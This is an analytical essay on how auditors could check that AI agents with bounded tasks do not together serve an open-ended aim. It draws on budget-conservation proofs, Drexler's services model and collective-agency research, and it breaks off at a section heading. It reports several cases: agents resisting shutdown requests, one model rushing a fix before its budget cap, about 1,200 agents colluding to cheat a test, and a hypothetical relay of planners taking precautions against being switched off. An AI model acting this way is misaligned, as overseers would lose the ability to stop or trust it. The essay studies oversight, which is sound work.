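# What to audit when AI agents with bounded tasks serve an open-ended aim

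## What is the unit-of-audit problem?

An AI agent is an AI model combined with software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, defines agents by this loop, so a chatbot that answers once and stops does not count. Businesses already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, often running many at once.

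Several writers on AI safety would like agents to have only bounded tasks, meaning tasks with a defined result, a cap on resources and a time limit. If a government made this a legal requirement, an outside auditor checking a firm's compliance would first have to choose the unit of audit, which is whatever the verdict is about, such as one agent or the whole firm. The choice matters because a firm could use bounded tasks to pursue an open-ended aim, which no finite set of completed tasks satisfies, such as gaining as much market share as possible. An auditor could inspect every agent the firm runs, correctly find each one bounded, and still miss that whoever assigns the tasks has no stopping point.

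### Why limit agents to bounded tasks

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that, unless its designers took special care, even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown and try to acquire resources simply because it pursues a goal. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) traces the idea from Omohundro to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who listed self-preservation and resource acquisition among the intermediate aims that serve many different final goals.

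The mathematics gives more support to the claim that agents will avoid shutdown than to the claim that they will accumulate resources at other agents' expense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about a toy world in which an agent can walk into one of two rooms or shut down. Most reward functions (ways of scoring outcomes) favour the move that keeps more options open. Shutdown keeps none open, so the best policy for most reward functions avoids it. Turner and colleagues only conjectured the further step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at other agents' expense. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also questions the informal argument, because an agent may have several goals, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, could work against self-preservation.

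A bounded task should weaken an agent's incentives to acquire money or computing power and to avoid shutdown, because neither helps once the agent has reached the result. *Task AGI*, an Alignment Forum entry on artificial general intelligence that carries out limited orders, counts a task as proper only if limited effort completes it and extra effort does not make the outcome count as better. Yudkowsky (2017) adds in *Limited AGI* that tasks of limited scope may need only limited powers. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pictured advanced AI as a collection of services. The forum LessWrong defines such a service as one that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time.

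An agent with a bounded task still has an incentive to avoid shutdown while the task is running, though. As Clark points out, if a goal takes time to reach, a shutdown before the end is a loss, and that applies to a two-hour job too. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven current models respond to shutdown requests. They took recorded stretches of software work, inserted a request to stop at ten points and in six wordings, and gave the agent a way to check that the request came from its real operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The worst model on the worst set, Qwen 3.8 27B, failed to comply in 11.7%. In 12% to 26% of the non-compliant responses, the agent put the task ahead of the request, and some agents carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. Most of the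 tasks were ordinary coding jobs with an end in sight, so the results show that bounding a task does not eliminate the problem. They do not show how much it helps, because the study had no matching group of agents with open-ended aims.

### What an auditor would confirm

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, suggests what an audit might check. OpenAI wants the scope of an agent's work recorded, including the tools it may use, its deadline and its maximum cost. Every scope must include a shutdown timer. Any subagents must work under the same scope and respect the same stop-work requests. A separate rule forbids the model to pursue self-preservation, or to accumulate computing power, data or credentials, as an end in itself. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date these rules to September 2025 and mention no change to them in updates up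 to August 2026.

An auditor with one agent to inspect could compare the record with the log of what the agent did, and could send a stop request to test its response. Any audit of this kind is limited because an agent's instructions are an imperfect guide to the goals that training has left in it. The auditor would also want to know whether the caps are only written in the agent's instructions or are enforced by its tools. On one of the coding sets that Biyani and colleagues used, the wording that agents disobeyed most often was a warning that they had used 95% of their budget and must stop. Kimi K3 responded to one such message by planning to apply its fix quickly, before the budget ran out. A cap that exists only in the agent's instructions is therefore weak evidence, and a payment tool that blocks the next purchase is much better evidence.

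OpenAI's timer stops the agent only "until a new scope is confirmed". Someone could confirm a new scope a minute later, and the passage doesn't limit how many times this can happen. The passage also extends an agent's scope to the agents it employs, but sets no matching requirement for whoever confirms the scopes.

### How one agent hands work to others

An orchestrator is an agent that splits work into tasks and hands them to other agents. A subagent receives a task from an orchestrator or a person and returns a result. The controller is the person, firm or AI system that ultimately decides which tasks come next.

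Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, has all three. The agent in the main conversation acts as orchestrator, and in everyday use the controller is the person typing. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes the sequence, which for a user with a slow program would run like this:

1. The user tells the orchestrator to make the program faster.
2. The orchestrator picks a subagent, perhaps a code reviewer, and writes it a task message: find the slow parts.
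3. The subagent starts with a fresh context, meaning the text the model has to work from. The context holds the subagent's own instructions, the task message and usually the project's standing notes. It does not hold the conversation between the user and the orchestrator.
4. The subagent runs its loop, using only the tools it has permission to use and, if the user has set a maximum number of turns, stopping there.
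5. It returns a summary. The files it read and the dead ends it explored stay behind.
6. The orchestrator reads the summary and writes the next task message, this time to a subagent that fixes code, with whatever that subagent needs to know.

Subagents start with a fresh context to save space and money, so a subagent can do its job well with no trace of the larger purpose in its context. An auditor could usually read every word the subagent received and learn only that someone wanted to find the slow parts of a program. The purpose may be visible if a firm writes it into the standing notes, or if the subagent is a "fork", which Claude Code offers and which inherits the entire conversation.

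Anthropic also sells a similar hosted service. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* states that with subagents, "the agent itself determines what happens next". The orchestrator can also write a program that runs many agents in the background. If a customer sets a budget for the session, these background runs pause at the limit and resume when the customer raises it. A customer can also tell the orchestrator to describe its plan and wait for approval, but the service has no approval step before a run starts, so it doesn't enforce the wait.

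Firms have good reasons, unrelated to avoiding rules, to split work among agents. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that delegation helps when the work divides into parts that depend little on one another. With one of the two models they tested, a single agent solved 77% of a set of hard command-line tasks, while three existing methods of splitting the work solved 67% to 71%. On a set of everyday assignments, the single agent scored 54, and a method that delegates only at natural breaks in the work scored 72.

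### The wholesaler and the auditor

A hypothetical wholesale firm sells supplies to cafés and shops. Its controller pursues expansion without limit and issues 150 tasks a day to subagents. One subagent looks for a cheaper source of paper cups, another buys a week of advertising in a single town, and another writes to twenty cafés that buy from a competitor. The tasks are largely independent, so they suit delegation well. Each has a defined result and a limit of 200 dollars and three hours, so the day's spending cannot exceed 30,000 dollars.

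An auditor thoroughly examines the subagent that bought the advertising. The record of its scope is complete, and its payment tool rejects anything over 200 dollars. The agent finished in two hours, and in a test it stops as soon as the auditor tells it to. Nothing in its context mentions expansion. The auditor correctly reports that the agent is bounded, and the same report would be correct for the subagent on any of the day's other 149 tasks.

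This is a component audit, meaning its verdict covers a single agent and not the arrangement that uses it. The auditor never looked at the controller's rule for choosing the next task. At this firm the rule is roughly to read yesterday's results and issue whichever 150 tasks seem most likely to win more business, and it keeps applying however high sales get. A rival wholesaler that will stop once it has forty new customers could use the same subagents with the same caps, and on a given day even the same task messages. A component audit would return the same verdict for both firms because they differ only in the rule.

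At the wholesaler, every part is bounded but the whole is not. The older literature on bounded goals dealt with the reverse. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, considers a system whose overall goal is bounded and asks whether some process inside it might still try, for instance, to improve memory efficiency as far as possible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is closer to the wholesaler's case. Drawing on unwanted behaviour in one of the company's own long-running models, it warns that steps which look acceptable one at a time can produce an outcome nobody would approve, so someone has to ask what the sequence is working toward. OpenAI was considering a single agent and could read that agent's whole record, but an auditor of the wholesaler may not have a complete record to read.

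### Who chooses the next task

How hard the rule is to find depends on who applies it. The easiest controller to examine is probably an AI orchestrator inside the deployment (the set of agents, tools, accounts and people working together in one configuration). Much of the rule should be written down in the orchestrator's instructions, the task messages and any program it wrote to run other agents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* advertises a console in which a customer can trace which agent did what, in what order and why. Claude Code saves each subagent's transcript in a separate file, which it deletes after 30 days by default. An auditor could ask for all of these records, but has no reason to if their brief covers only a single subagent.

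When the controller is human, the written record may begin with the task message. The wholesaler's owner reads the sales figures and types out the day's tasks, while the wish to expand without limit may appear in a business plan or nowhere at all. Human orders were part of the bounded-task idea from early on. The Alignment Forum's entry on task AGI defines such a system by the series of human orders it follows. The entry also identifies an ongoing moral hazard, because the system may keep tempting its users for as long as they use it. Reid and colleagues leave this problem out of their framework, which does not examine failures in which a human principal, the person an agent acts for, departs from the agreed rules.

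The auditor may also be unable to see the controller. The wholesaler's tasks might arrive through a reseller's account or from another company's agent. The delegation chain is the sequence of people and agents that a task passed through before an agent carried it out. Here the auditor can trace it back only as far as the account. The controller may be a person or an orchestrator, and the task messages could look the same either way.

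### Four candidate units

The narrowest candidate for the unit of audit is a single agent and its scope, such as the subagent that bought the advertising. A wider unit is the deployment, which includes all 150 daily tasks, the subagents' shared accounts and tools, any orchestrator, and the staff who direct the work. The firm is wider still and adds the owner's plans and any other deployments it runs under separate accounts. A network is a group of firms, or of agents from several firms, whose work serves one end. The wholesaler would be part of a network if its controller also gave tasks to agents at a haulage company and an advertising agency.

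The framework by Reid and colleagues describes three arrangements of agents, which help to place these units. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them, as in a deployment or a firm. Networks fall under the other two. In one, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and none can act on the whole system alone. In the other, agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

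## Can bounded tasks add up to an unbounded whole?

Whether a collection of bounded agents stays bounded as a whole depends on what passes from one task to the next and on what limits the number of tasks. If such collections always stayed bounded, an auditor would only need to inspect agents one at a time. Drexler made the fullest case for building advanced AI out of bounded parts. He wanted the abilities of a general agent without any single entity pursuing an open-ended goal.

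### Drexler's case for services

Machine translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A translation system may draw on extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task still ends when it has translated the sentence. Optimising the system for quality and efficiency will tend to remove any effort it wastes on acquiring money or computing power. Drexler concluded that people could apply even superhuman ability to such bounded tasks.

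Although a translation service is not a general intelligence, a collection of services can come to cover anything a general agent could do, because developing a new service is also a task. When a client wants something that no existing service can do, a development service builds a new one or assembles it from others. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services. He also treated management as a set of bounded tasks: finding out what users want, choosing and configuring systems, supplying them with resources, and monitoring their quality.

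Drexler thought the case for calling such a collection one big agent was extraordinarily weak. Services can compete for a job or criticise one another's proposals, and there is no standard way to merge the goals of several agents into one. He objected even to drawing a boundary round a set of agents and treating it as a single entity, because a client can choose between one agent and its competitor, and a single entity would not offer that choice.

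A deployment and a firm are both boundaries of this kind, so the objection applies to the unit of audit, though it seems weaker there. An auditor can add up the spending of 150 subagents without assuming that they think as a single agent. And the wholesaler's subagents don't compete with or criticise each other, because one controller assigns all the work.

Drexler acknowledged that dangers would remain. He thought it natural for organisations and AI agents that employ services to pursue resources and self-preservation eagerly, even if the services themselves did not. He saw no bright line between a pool of services and an agent, and he singled out people who build "money-maximizers" as a particularly difficult problem. He also expected the system as a whole to drift towards acquiring resources without anyone planning it, much as the global economy does. He called such drifts tropisms, after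 the growth of plants towards light. The wholesaler is hardly a counterexample to his model, because its subagents are the services he described and its owner is the kind of client he warned about.

### Who combines the services

Richard Ngo's main objection in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) is that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

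Many complex tasks don't split cleanly among weak services. To write his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. He expected a system whose modules must each do a job that people can name and understand to lose to one that had learned its own division of labour. Yuan and colleagues got mixed results from delegation, which suggests that some tasks split better than others.

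The problem with strong services arises in the service that combines the others, which Ngo called an overseer. Ngo argued that it would need a broad understanding of the world. It would probably also need to work for arbitrarily long stretches, because it has to carry out and monitor long plans. If it had a goal of its own, it could use the bounded modules to achieve that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. Their remaining disagreement would then be about how well such an overseer competes.

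That answer doesn't help an auditor much, though. Suppose the wholesaler's owner steps back and a planning agent takes over. With an hour and 20 dollars, it must read yesterday's results, issue 150 tasks, start tomorrow's planning agent with the same instructions, and stop. Every agent in the firm, including the planner, now has a bounded task, but the firm keeps expanding without limit because each planner is told to start a successor. An auditor reading the planner's instructions could find this problem, but only by asking what the task causes after it ends, as well as whether it ends.

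A single planning service can have a similar effect without starting anything. In the discussion under AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why a bounded service told to plan a cure for cancer couldn't return a plan that involves human extinction and deceiving anyone who might object. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would then be "one level up", in the plan rather than the service. He expected them to be easier to deal with there, since people can inspect a plan and ask for one in more careful terms, but he admitted that he couldn't fully say why. The wholesaler's planner could finish in ten minutes and still produce a ten-year plan to buy every competitor, because the bound applies only to writing the plan.

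Ngo and Drexler came closest to agreeing about firms. Ngo expected pressure to remove people for efficiency. He argued that once a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's strategic advice, the firm has no reason to keep them, and the system that takes over may well get a goal such as maximising shareholder value. By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that this is dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. Drexler had predicted in his report that senior people would keep strategic decisions for themselves, because speed matters less for those decisions and people can judge the advice they receive. The arithmetic below is the same whether a person or an AI issues the tasks.

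### Open agencies

Drexler later reworked the services model around language models. In what he calls an open agency, generative models propose several plans in response to a prompt, and separate critics help people choose among them. Task agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while other systems monitor the results and guide revisions. One large model could fill all of these roles.

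The design would give an auditor something the wholesaler's auditor lacked, a written plan, kept outside the agents, that shows where the tasks lead. It does less to keep the work bounded. Drexler contrasts unitary agents, whose open-ended goals may motivate secret plans to gain power, with agencies, whose bounded tasks come with limits on time and budget. A reader commenting on *The Open Agency Model* objected that a developer could put the same limits on a unitary agent. That seems right, and nothing about an open agency stops its users from giving it one goal after another indefinitely. Drexler wanted threat models for a world with open agencies to include dangerous agents under human direction.

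### Counting the tasks

Let *b* be the most that any one task can cost, and let *n*(*T*) be the number of tasks that the controller has issued by time *T*. The total cost *C*(*T*) then satisfies

*C*(*T*) ≤ *b* × *n*(*T*).

The right-hand side has a ceiling only if *n*(*T*) has one. A cap on each task fixes *b* and leaves *n*(*T*) to the controller.

The wholesaler issues 150 tasks a day, or 54,750 a year. At 200 dollars each, a year's tasks may cost up to 10.95 million dollars. If every task takes its full three hours, the day's tasks use 450 hours of agent time, which is equivalent to about 19 agents working around the clock, even though no single agent runs for more than three hours.

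Lowering the cap on each task does little by itself to limit total spending. If a regulator halves the cap to 100 dollars, the controller can issue 300 tasks a day and spend as much as before. Capping the number of tasks per day does more, because it limits how fast spending can grow, but it still sets no final limit. Ten years of 150 tasks a day at 200 dollars each come to 109.5 million dollars.

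An endless series of tasks can have a finite total cost if the spending caps shrink fast enough. If the first task may cost 200 dollars, the next 100, the next 50 and so on, the total never reaches 400. Halving the cap each time would be impractical for a business, but a shared budget works somewhat similarly, because each task can spend only what earlier tasks have left.

Money also doesn't fully measure what accumulates across tasks. The advertising subagent works for two hours and buys a week of advertisements. One such task a day, each for a different town, keeps advertisements running in seven towns at once. A daily task of writing to twenty new cafés costs almost nothing but reaches 7,300 cafés in a year.

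An unlimited number of tasks does not prove that anyone has an unlimited aim. A help desk may answer 150 questions a day for decades without anyone wanting it to grow. The wholesaler differs in its rule for choosing tasks, which an auditor cannot learn by counting them.

### How finished tasks become one project

A high task count matters more when each task can build on the last. Drexler's safety case included a way to prevent this, though he meant it to stop AI systems from colluding to deceive people. He suggested running fixed copies of a system on separate problems, so that each copy makes one decision without information about earlier ones. If the wholesaler's subagents worked like that, with no record of past results anywhere, none of its 150 tasks a day could build on earlier ones.

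Most useful deployments keep some information between tasks. For example, the orchestrator in Claude Code passes one subagent's findings to the next. At the wholesaler, suppose Monday's subagent finds out which cafés are unhappy with their supplier and saves a list. On Tuesday, another reads the list, writes to those cafés and saves the replies. On Wednesday, a third uses the replies to offer each café a price. Each agent stops within three hours, but together they run a three-day sales campaign that could have lasted three years. Similarly, a computer that restarts every three hours can do a calculation of any length if it saves its work.

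Shah raised a related worry about Drexler's model, that a trained system with external memory might carry out planning it was not directly trained to do. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), which compares bounded services with two other designs, describes today's language-model agents as a trained core joined to engineered software, with the state that steers the work stored outside the core. An auditor who examines only the model and its instructions for one task would miss that state.

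Deleting the shared files would slow the wholesaler down but wouldn't entirely disconnect one day's work from the next, because results also last outside the files. A café that switched suppliers on Wednesday is still a customer on Thursday, and the sales figures show it. The bank balance also carries results forward. If Monday's tasks earn more than they cost, the earnings pay for Tuesday's tasks, and the project needs no more money from outside.

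### When the bounds do add up

For cost, at least, there is a known remedy, which is to take every allotment out of the budget of whoever grants it. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) states the rule for teams of agents that write software. If agent *A* has budget *B*<sub>A</sub>, spends *c*<sub>A</sub> itself and gives its subagents budgets *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on, then

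*c*<sub>A</sub> + *B*₁ + *B*₂ + … ≤ *B*<sub>A</sub>.

When every agent obeys this rule and stays within its own budget, the whole tree of agents spends no more than the root budget, the one at the top. The proof starts with the agents that have no subagents, each of which spends at most its own budget. One level up, the subagents spend at most their allotments. Those allotments plus the agent's own spending fit inside its budget, so the agent and everything below it stay within that budget. The same step repeats up to the root. The result holds for any number of agents, and retries draw on the same pool. Software can check a proposed tree against the rule in one pass, before any agent runs.

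Suppose the wholesaler has a root budget of 100,000 dollars. The orchestrator keeps 10,000 and gives 30,000 each to three agents that handle suppliers, advertising and customers. The advertising agent spends 5,000 itself and gives 25 subagents 1,000 each. If it instead created 25,000 subagents with a dollar each, the firm's total spending would still be at most 100,000. At the earlier pace of 150 tasks a day and 200 dollars a task, the money runs out on the fourth day. The relay of planning agents also stops, since each planner has to fund its successor from what remains.

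Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, proposed a similar rule after an expensive accident. In late 2025, an engineering team ran a research system with four agents, and two of them kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until a bill for $47,000 arrived. Nobody had set a budget or a stopping condition. Ye and Tan compared eight major software frameworks for building agents. All eight let developers limit iterations and running time, but none had a built-in rule to keep subagents' budgets within their parent's. Developers using these frameworks would therefore have found it easier to limit each run than the total.

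Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that lost messages can cause overspending even when every allotment looks reasonable at the time. In their example, a coordinator has permission for two purchases and gives one each to workers A and B. B makes its purchase. A sends a payment, but the reply gets lost, so the software treats A as failed and gives its allowance to B. B spends it, and then A's original payment goes through. The coordinator had permission for two purchases but has now made three.

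Zhu and Wang reserve the maximum charge before a payment goes out and count it as spent until reliable evidence shows otherwise, no matter how long that takes. If two branches pass work to the same reviewer and both refer to the same 1,000 dollars, the reviewer must not end up with 2,000. Branches that lose contact cannot all keep spending safely from one pool, so each needs its own share in advance.

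Zhu and Wang prove that their method keeps spending within the budget if every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the rules. An auditor would have to check that condition separately. If one of the wholesaler's subagents can also charge a company card directly, the proof doesn't cover those charges. The wholesaler would also have to count gross spending, because adding each day's sales income back into the budget would remove the limit on total spending. The budget limits only the quantities someone counts, but Zhu and Wang allow for several besides money, such as the number of actions or the disclosures made to a particular recipient. The wholesaler could therefore set a budget for its letters to cafés, which a dollar limit would barely restrict.

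### Who renews the budget

Firms rarely set a budget only once. If the wholesaler renews its 100,000-dollar budget every month, it can spend 1.2 million dollars a year, with no limit on the total over time. The proof covers one tree of agents under one root, and each renewal starts another tree.

| Limit on the wholesaler | Most it can spend in one year | Most it can spend in ten years |
|---|---|---|
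| 200 dollars per task | No limit | No limit |
| 200 dollars per task, 150 tasks a day | $10.95 million | $109.5 million |
| 100,000 dollars, with no renewal | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 100,000 dollars, with monthly renewal | $1.2 million | $12 million |

Whether the whole is bounded then depends on whoever renews the budget. This makes the auditor's job easier, because there are now twelve decisions a year to examine instead of 54,750. The auditor can ask what the person or system looks at before renewing, and what would lead them to refuse. If a script renews the budget automatically, the budget only limits the rate of spending. If the owner decides each month, the auditor can use each renewal to ask where the firm means to stop. This owner has no stopping point and will presumably renew for as long as expansion is profitable. The budget therefore limits how much can happen between renewals,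 but the aim remains open-ended.

### Narrower permissions are not smaller budgets

A firm whose agents always hand on less authority than they hold, which security engineers call attenuation, does not necessarily have this protection. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines an agent's authority as the unexpired permissions held at every step of its delegation chain. Suppose the wholesaler's owner may pay suppliers, buy advertising and write to customers. If the orchestrator may do only the last two, and a subagent may only buy advertising in one town, the subagent can never pay a supplier. The idea's closest ancestor is the macaroon, a digital credential to which a holder can add restrictions that nobody can remove.

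Attenuation limits the damage when something goes wrong inside one agent. A malicious web page that tricks the advertising subagent cannot make it empty the supplier account. But attenuation does not limit the total across agents, because the overlap of permissions is the same for the thousandth subagent as for the first. Spending 200 dollars uses up the money, but it does not use up a permission to spend up to 200 dollars.

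Zhu and Wang give an example from AIP, a protocol for identifying agents and passing authority between them. An AIP credential can carry a dollar ceiling that shrinks as authority passes down the chain. But the ceiling applies to each credential separately, and the software that runs the agents has to track the total. An orchestrator with a ceiling of 100,000 dollars could therefore give three agents ceilings of 50,000 each. Each agent has a lower ceiling than the orchestrator, but together the three can spend 150,000. If the orchestrator had to subtract each grant from its own budget, the third agent would get nothing.

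Strict narrowing eventually ends any single chain. If the owner starts with ten permissions and every hand-off drops at least one, no permissions remain after ten hand-offs. This is little help at the wholesaler, because the chains there are only a step or two long and the controller can start any number of them.

Tallam recognises that a series of permitted actions can change a business in ways that nobody authorised. The proposed architecture therefore tracks what has happened in a session, so an agent that has read confidential material may lose the right to send anything outside. Unlike a component audit, it takes earlier events into account when assessing an action. It would probably not flag the wholesaler's case, because each task could be a separate session, and the owner authorised the outcome and wants more of it.

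### A precedent from computer security

Computer security researchers learned decades ago that a system can lack a property that all its parts have. A system has the secrecy property called non-interference if what ordinary users see does not depend on what users with access to secrets do. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that two systems can each have a version of this property while the system formed by connecting them does not.

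Two machines that reveal no secrets separately can reveal one when connected. Suppose each machine receives secret messages and also sends out secret messages at random. At a signal, it publicly announces whether the total number of messages it has sent and received is odd or even. One machine's announcement doesn't reveal whether a user sent a secret message, because the machine's own random messages could account for either answer. But suppose the machines send their random messages to each other and stop counting at the same moment. Both count all the traffic between them, so their answers can differ only if a message came in from outside. An observer who hears different answers therefore learns that someone sent a secret message.

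McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, responded with a different property, restrictiveness. When systems that have this property are connected, the combined system has it too. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) later proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference itself is preserved as long as the connections contain no feedback. They also found a way to preserve non-interference when connecting systems with feedback.

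The wholesaler also has feedback, since yesterday's results shape today's tasks, but the parallel with McCullough's result is loose. The failure he describes needs only two components and comes from how they interact. In contrast, two agents with spending caps, or any fixed number of them, always have a capped total. Total spending can grow without limit only if the number of tasks does. Feedback makes the spending more effective at winning business, but it isn't what makes the spending unlimited. The total would also grow without limit if a timer issued the same 150 tasks every morning and ignored the results.

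The original version of the wholesaler also differs from McCullough's example because the auditor never inspected the owner, whereas McCullough's components all pass inspection. One could therefore say that the audit left out the unbounded part. The relay of planning agents is a closer match, because every agent has a bounded task and the whole still has no end. McCullough's theorem does not prove anything about the relay, but his remedy carries over fairly well. He looked for a property that still holds when components are connected. For spending, a budget that shrinks with every grant is such a property.

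## Does it matter whether a person or an AI holds the open-ended aim?

The wholesaler can expand without limit under its owner or under a relay of planning agents. Whether a rule requiring bounded goals should treat these cases differently depends on what the rule is for. A government might want the rule to keep AI systems from having reasons to gain power or resist shutdown, to keep people able to stop the activity, or to limit the power anyone gathers by using AI.

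These purposes lead to different answers depending on who controls the wholesaler. A hands-on owner chooses all 150 tasks every day. An approving owner lets an AI orchestrator propose the tasks and accepts the whole list at once. An absent owner has told the orchestrator to expand the business and left it running.

### Keeping AI systems from having reasons to seek power

The idea of bounded tasks came from worries about the incentives of AI systems themselves. In the comments on his post *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Ngo explained that the main arguments for expecting danger assume properties such as agency and unbounded goals. He thought a system with less of these properties was safer because the arguments applied to it less. Wei Dai disagreed, arguing that there are many separate routes to a bad outcome and that most designs are probably unsafe anyway. But both were discussing the properties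 of AI systems, not a person's unbounded goal.

If this is the rule's only purpose, the hands-on owner probably complies. No AI system at the firm has the open-ended aim, and an auditor can establish that by checking every agent individually.

In the case of the absent owner, the subagents would still pass, but the orchestrator has an open-ended aim, along with the incentives that the rule is meant to prevent. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a system in which the orchestrator can act directly, delegate a subtask or finish, so the orchestrator decides when the whole job is done. An orchestrator told to expand without limit would never have grounds to finish. An audit of individual agents could still catch this if it included the orchestrator.

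When an owner approves the orchestrator's proposals, the answer depends on the orchestrator's instructions. If the owner asks each morning for a list of that day's tasks, the orchestrator's job ends when it delivers the list. If the orchestrator has a standing instruction to propose whatever expands the business most, it has an open-ended aim but needs the owner's permission to act on it. It would then have a reason to word its proposals so that the owner approves them.

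The relay is harder to classify because none of its planning agents has an open-ended aim. If anything in the relay has one, it is the group.

### Can a group have a goal that no member has?

Ngo expected a group of AI systems to be less goal-directed than a single system of equal ability, because the group's members may have conflicting goals. He also thought that competition between members could lead the whole group to behave dangerously, much as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. Such a group could be difficult to correct, because it is hard to tell how much each member contributed to a shared task.

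Ngo was describing generally capable systems that may each have large goals of their own, and he distinguished them from Drexler's services. His reason for expecting weaker group goals is little reassurance about the wholesaler, because its subagents have no ambitions that conflict with expansion.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) analyse a simple system with a goal that neither of its parts has. In an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning, the actor chooses an action and the critic predicts how much reward the action will bring. The actor's goal is to get the highest prediction, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a version with a single decision, the pair can be modelled as one agent whose goal is to maximise the reward itself.

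On one definition, a group is an agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed correctly predicts its behaviour, including what it does after someone changes its parts. In one simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on pollution levels. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent. When the median vote decided, their errors were 89% smaller than if they had assumed no change, but when a randomly chosen citizen decided, their errors were 9% larger. So how a group combines its members' choices can affect whether it behaves like one agent.

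Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group is not an agent in any interesting sense if each member's way of deciding stays the same whatever happens to the rest of the system. The timer that issues the same 150 tasks every morning, together with its subagents, would be such a group if the subagents never change either. Because that group could still run indefinitely, ruling out a group goal does not rule out unbounded spending.

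Their test probably counts the relay as an agent that seeks more business. One could predict that the planners would switch to writing letters if advertising became expensive. But the same prediction works for the hands-on owner's firm, so the test can reveal the aim of the whole without showing whether a person or an AI system holds it. An auditor concerned with AI incentives would have to ask a more specific question, such as whether the relay does anything to protect itself. One planner might note in the shared files that someone had tried to switch the relay off, and later planners might take precautions because an interruption would hurt sales. The relay would then resist shutdown even though no planner lasts more than an hour. The auditor would need to examine the deployment, including its files, to find this out.

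Philosophers disagree about whether groups act. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) contrasts the view that a corporation is an agent in its own right with Lewis's view, from shortly after the Second World War, that only individuals act and are responsible for their actions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes the first view, suggesting that fully automated corporations could have motives distinct from those of their members. An auditor can examine the relay without settling this. On Lewis's view, the auditor would look for the person who set it up.

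One partial example of agents taking up an aim that nobody gave them comes from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation found a way to communicate. Many joined shared projects to cheat on a test, some at the risk of failing their own tasks, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The example is partial because many of the agents were also trying to pass the test themselves. The investigators also warn that the AI tools they used may have exaggerated the coordination. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares the episode with how people organise in disasters and emphasises the range of responses, as some agents directed the work while others declined to join or challenged their peers. On both accounts, giving each agent a separate task did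 not keep the group to those tasks.

### What happens if the controller stops?

If the rule is meant to ensure that activity can be stopped, an auditor can ask what would happen if the controller stopped giving instructions. In a comment on Ngo's post, Donald Hobson proposed a similar test for telling one AI system from several, which involves cutting every cable between two sets of computers and seeing whether both sides still pursue goals. The auditor could cut the link between the controller and the subagents and watch whether new tasks appear.

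Suppose the hands-on owner falls ill at noon. The subagents finish or reach their limits by three o'clock, and no new tasks start. The owner still has the open-ended aim, but nothing at the firm acts on it until the owner returns. If a regulator orders the owner to stop and the owner obeys, the work ends just as quickly.

The approving owner's firm halts only after it finishes the tasks the owner has already approved. Those might be the rest of one day's list, but if the owner approves a month's tasks in advance, 4,500 of them can still start, one after another, before the firm halts. The halt is also reliable only if the software enforces the wait for approval.

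When the owner is absent, their illness changes nothing, so the auditor has to stop the orchestrator instead and then check whether anything restarts it. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes saved tasks that can start on a schedule, at another program's request or in response to an event on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These tasks run on Anthropic's computers and continue after the user closes their laptop. Anthropic also offers a repeating command that needs an open session, and a desktop scheduler that needs only a running machine. An instruction to look for new customers every morning could end with the session or continue indefinitely, depending on which option the owner chose.

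Whether a person or an AI system holds the open-ended aim matters less than whether the work can continue without them. To check whether a deployment can be stopped, the auditor must treat the deployment and anything that can start or restart it as one unit. That includes a schedule, which has no aim but can issue the next task.

Stopping the most visible coordinator may not stop the group. In the July incident, one agent directed hundreds of others, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) argues that such a leader can be blamed without being the main cause of what the group does, because agents also act on assignments and conventions left by others. Activity fell sharply after the main coordinators' runs ended. But many other runs had also ended by then and the project was producing little of use,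 so the fall doesn't show that removing the coordinators would have stopped the project. Stopping a group can be awkward even in ordinary products. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* lists shutdown behaviour among the known limitations of an experimental feature that lets one session direct several others.

### Limiting the power anyone gathers

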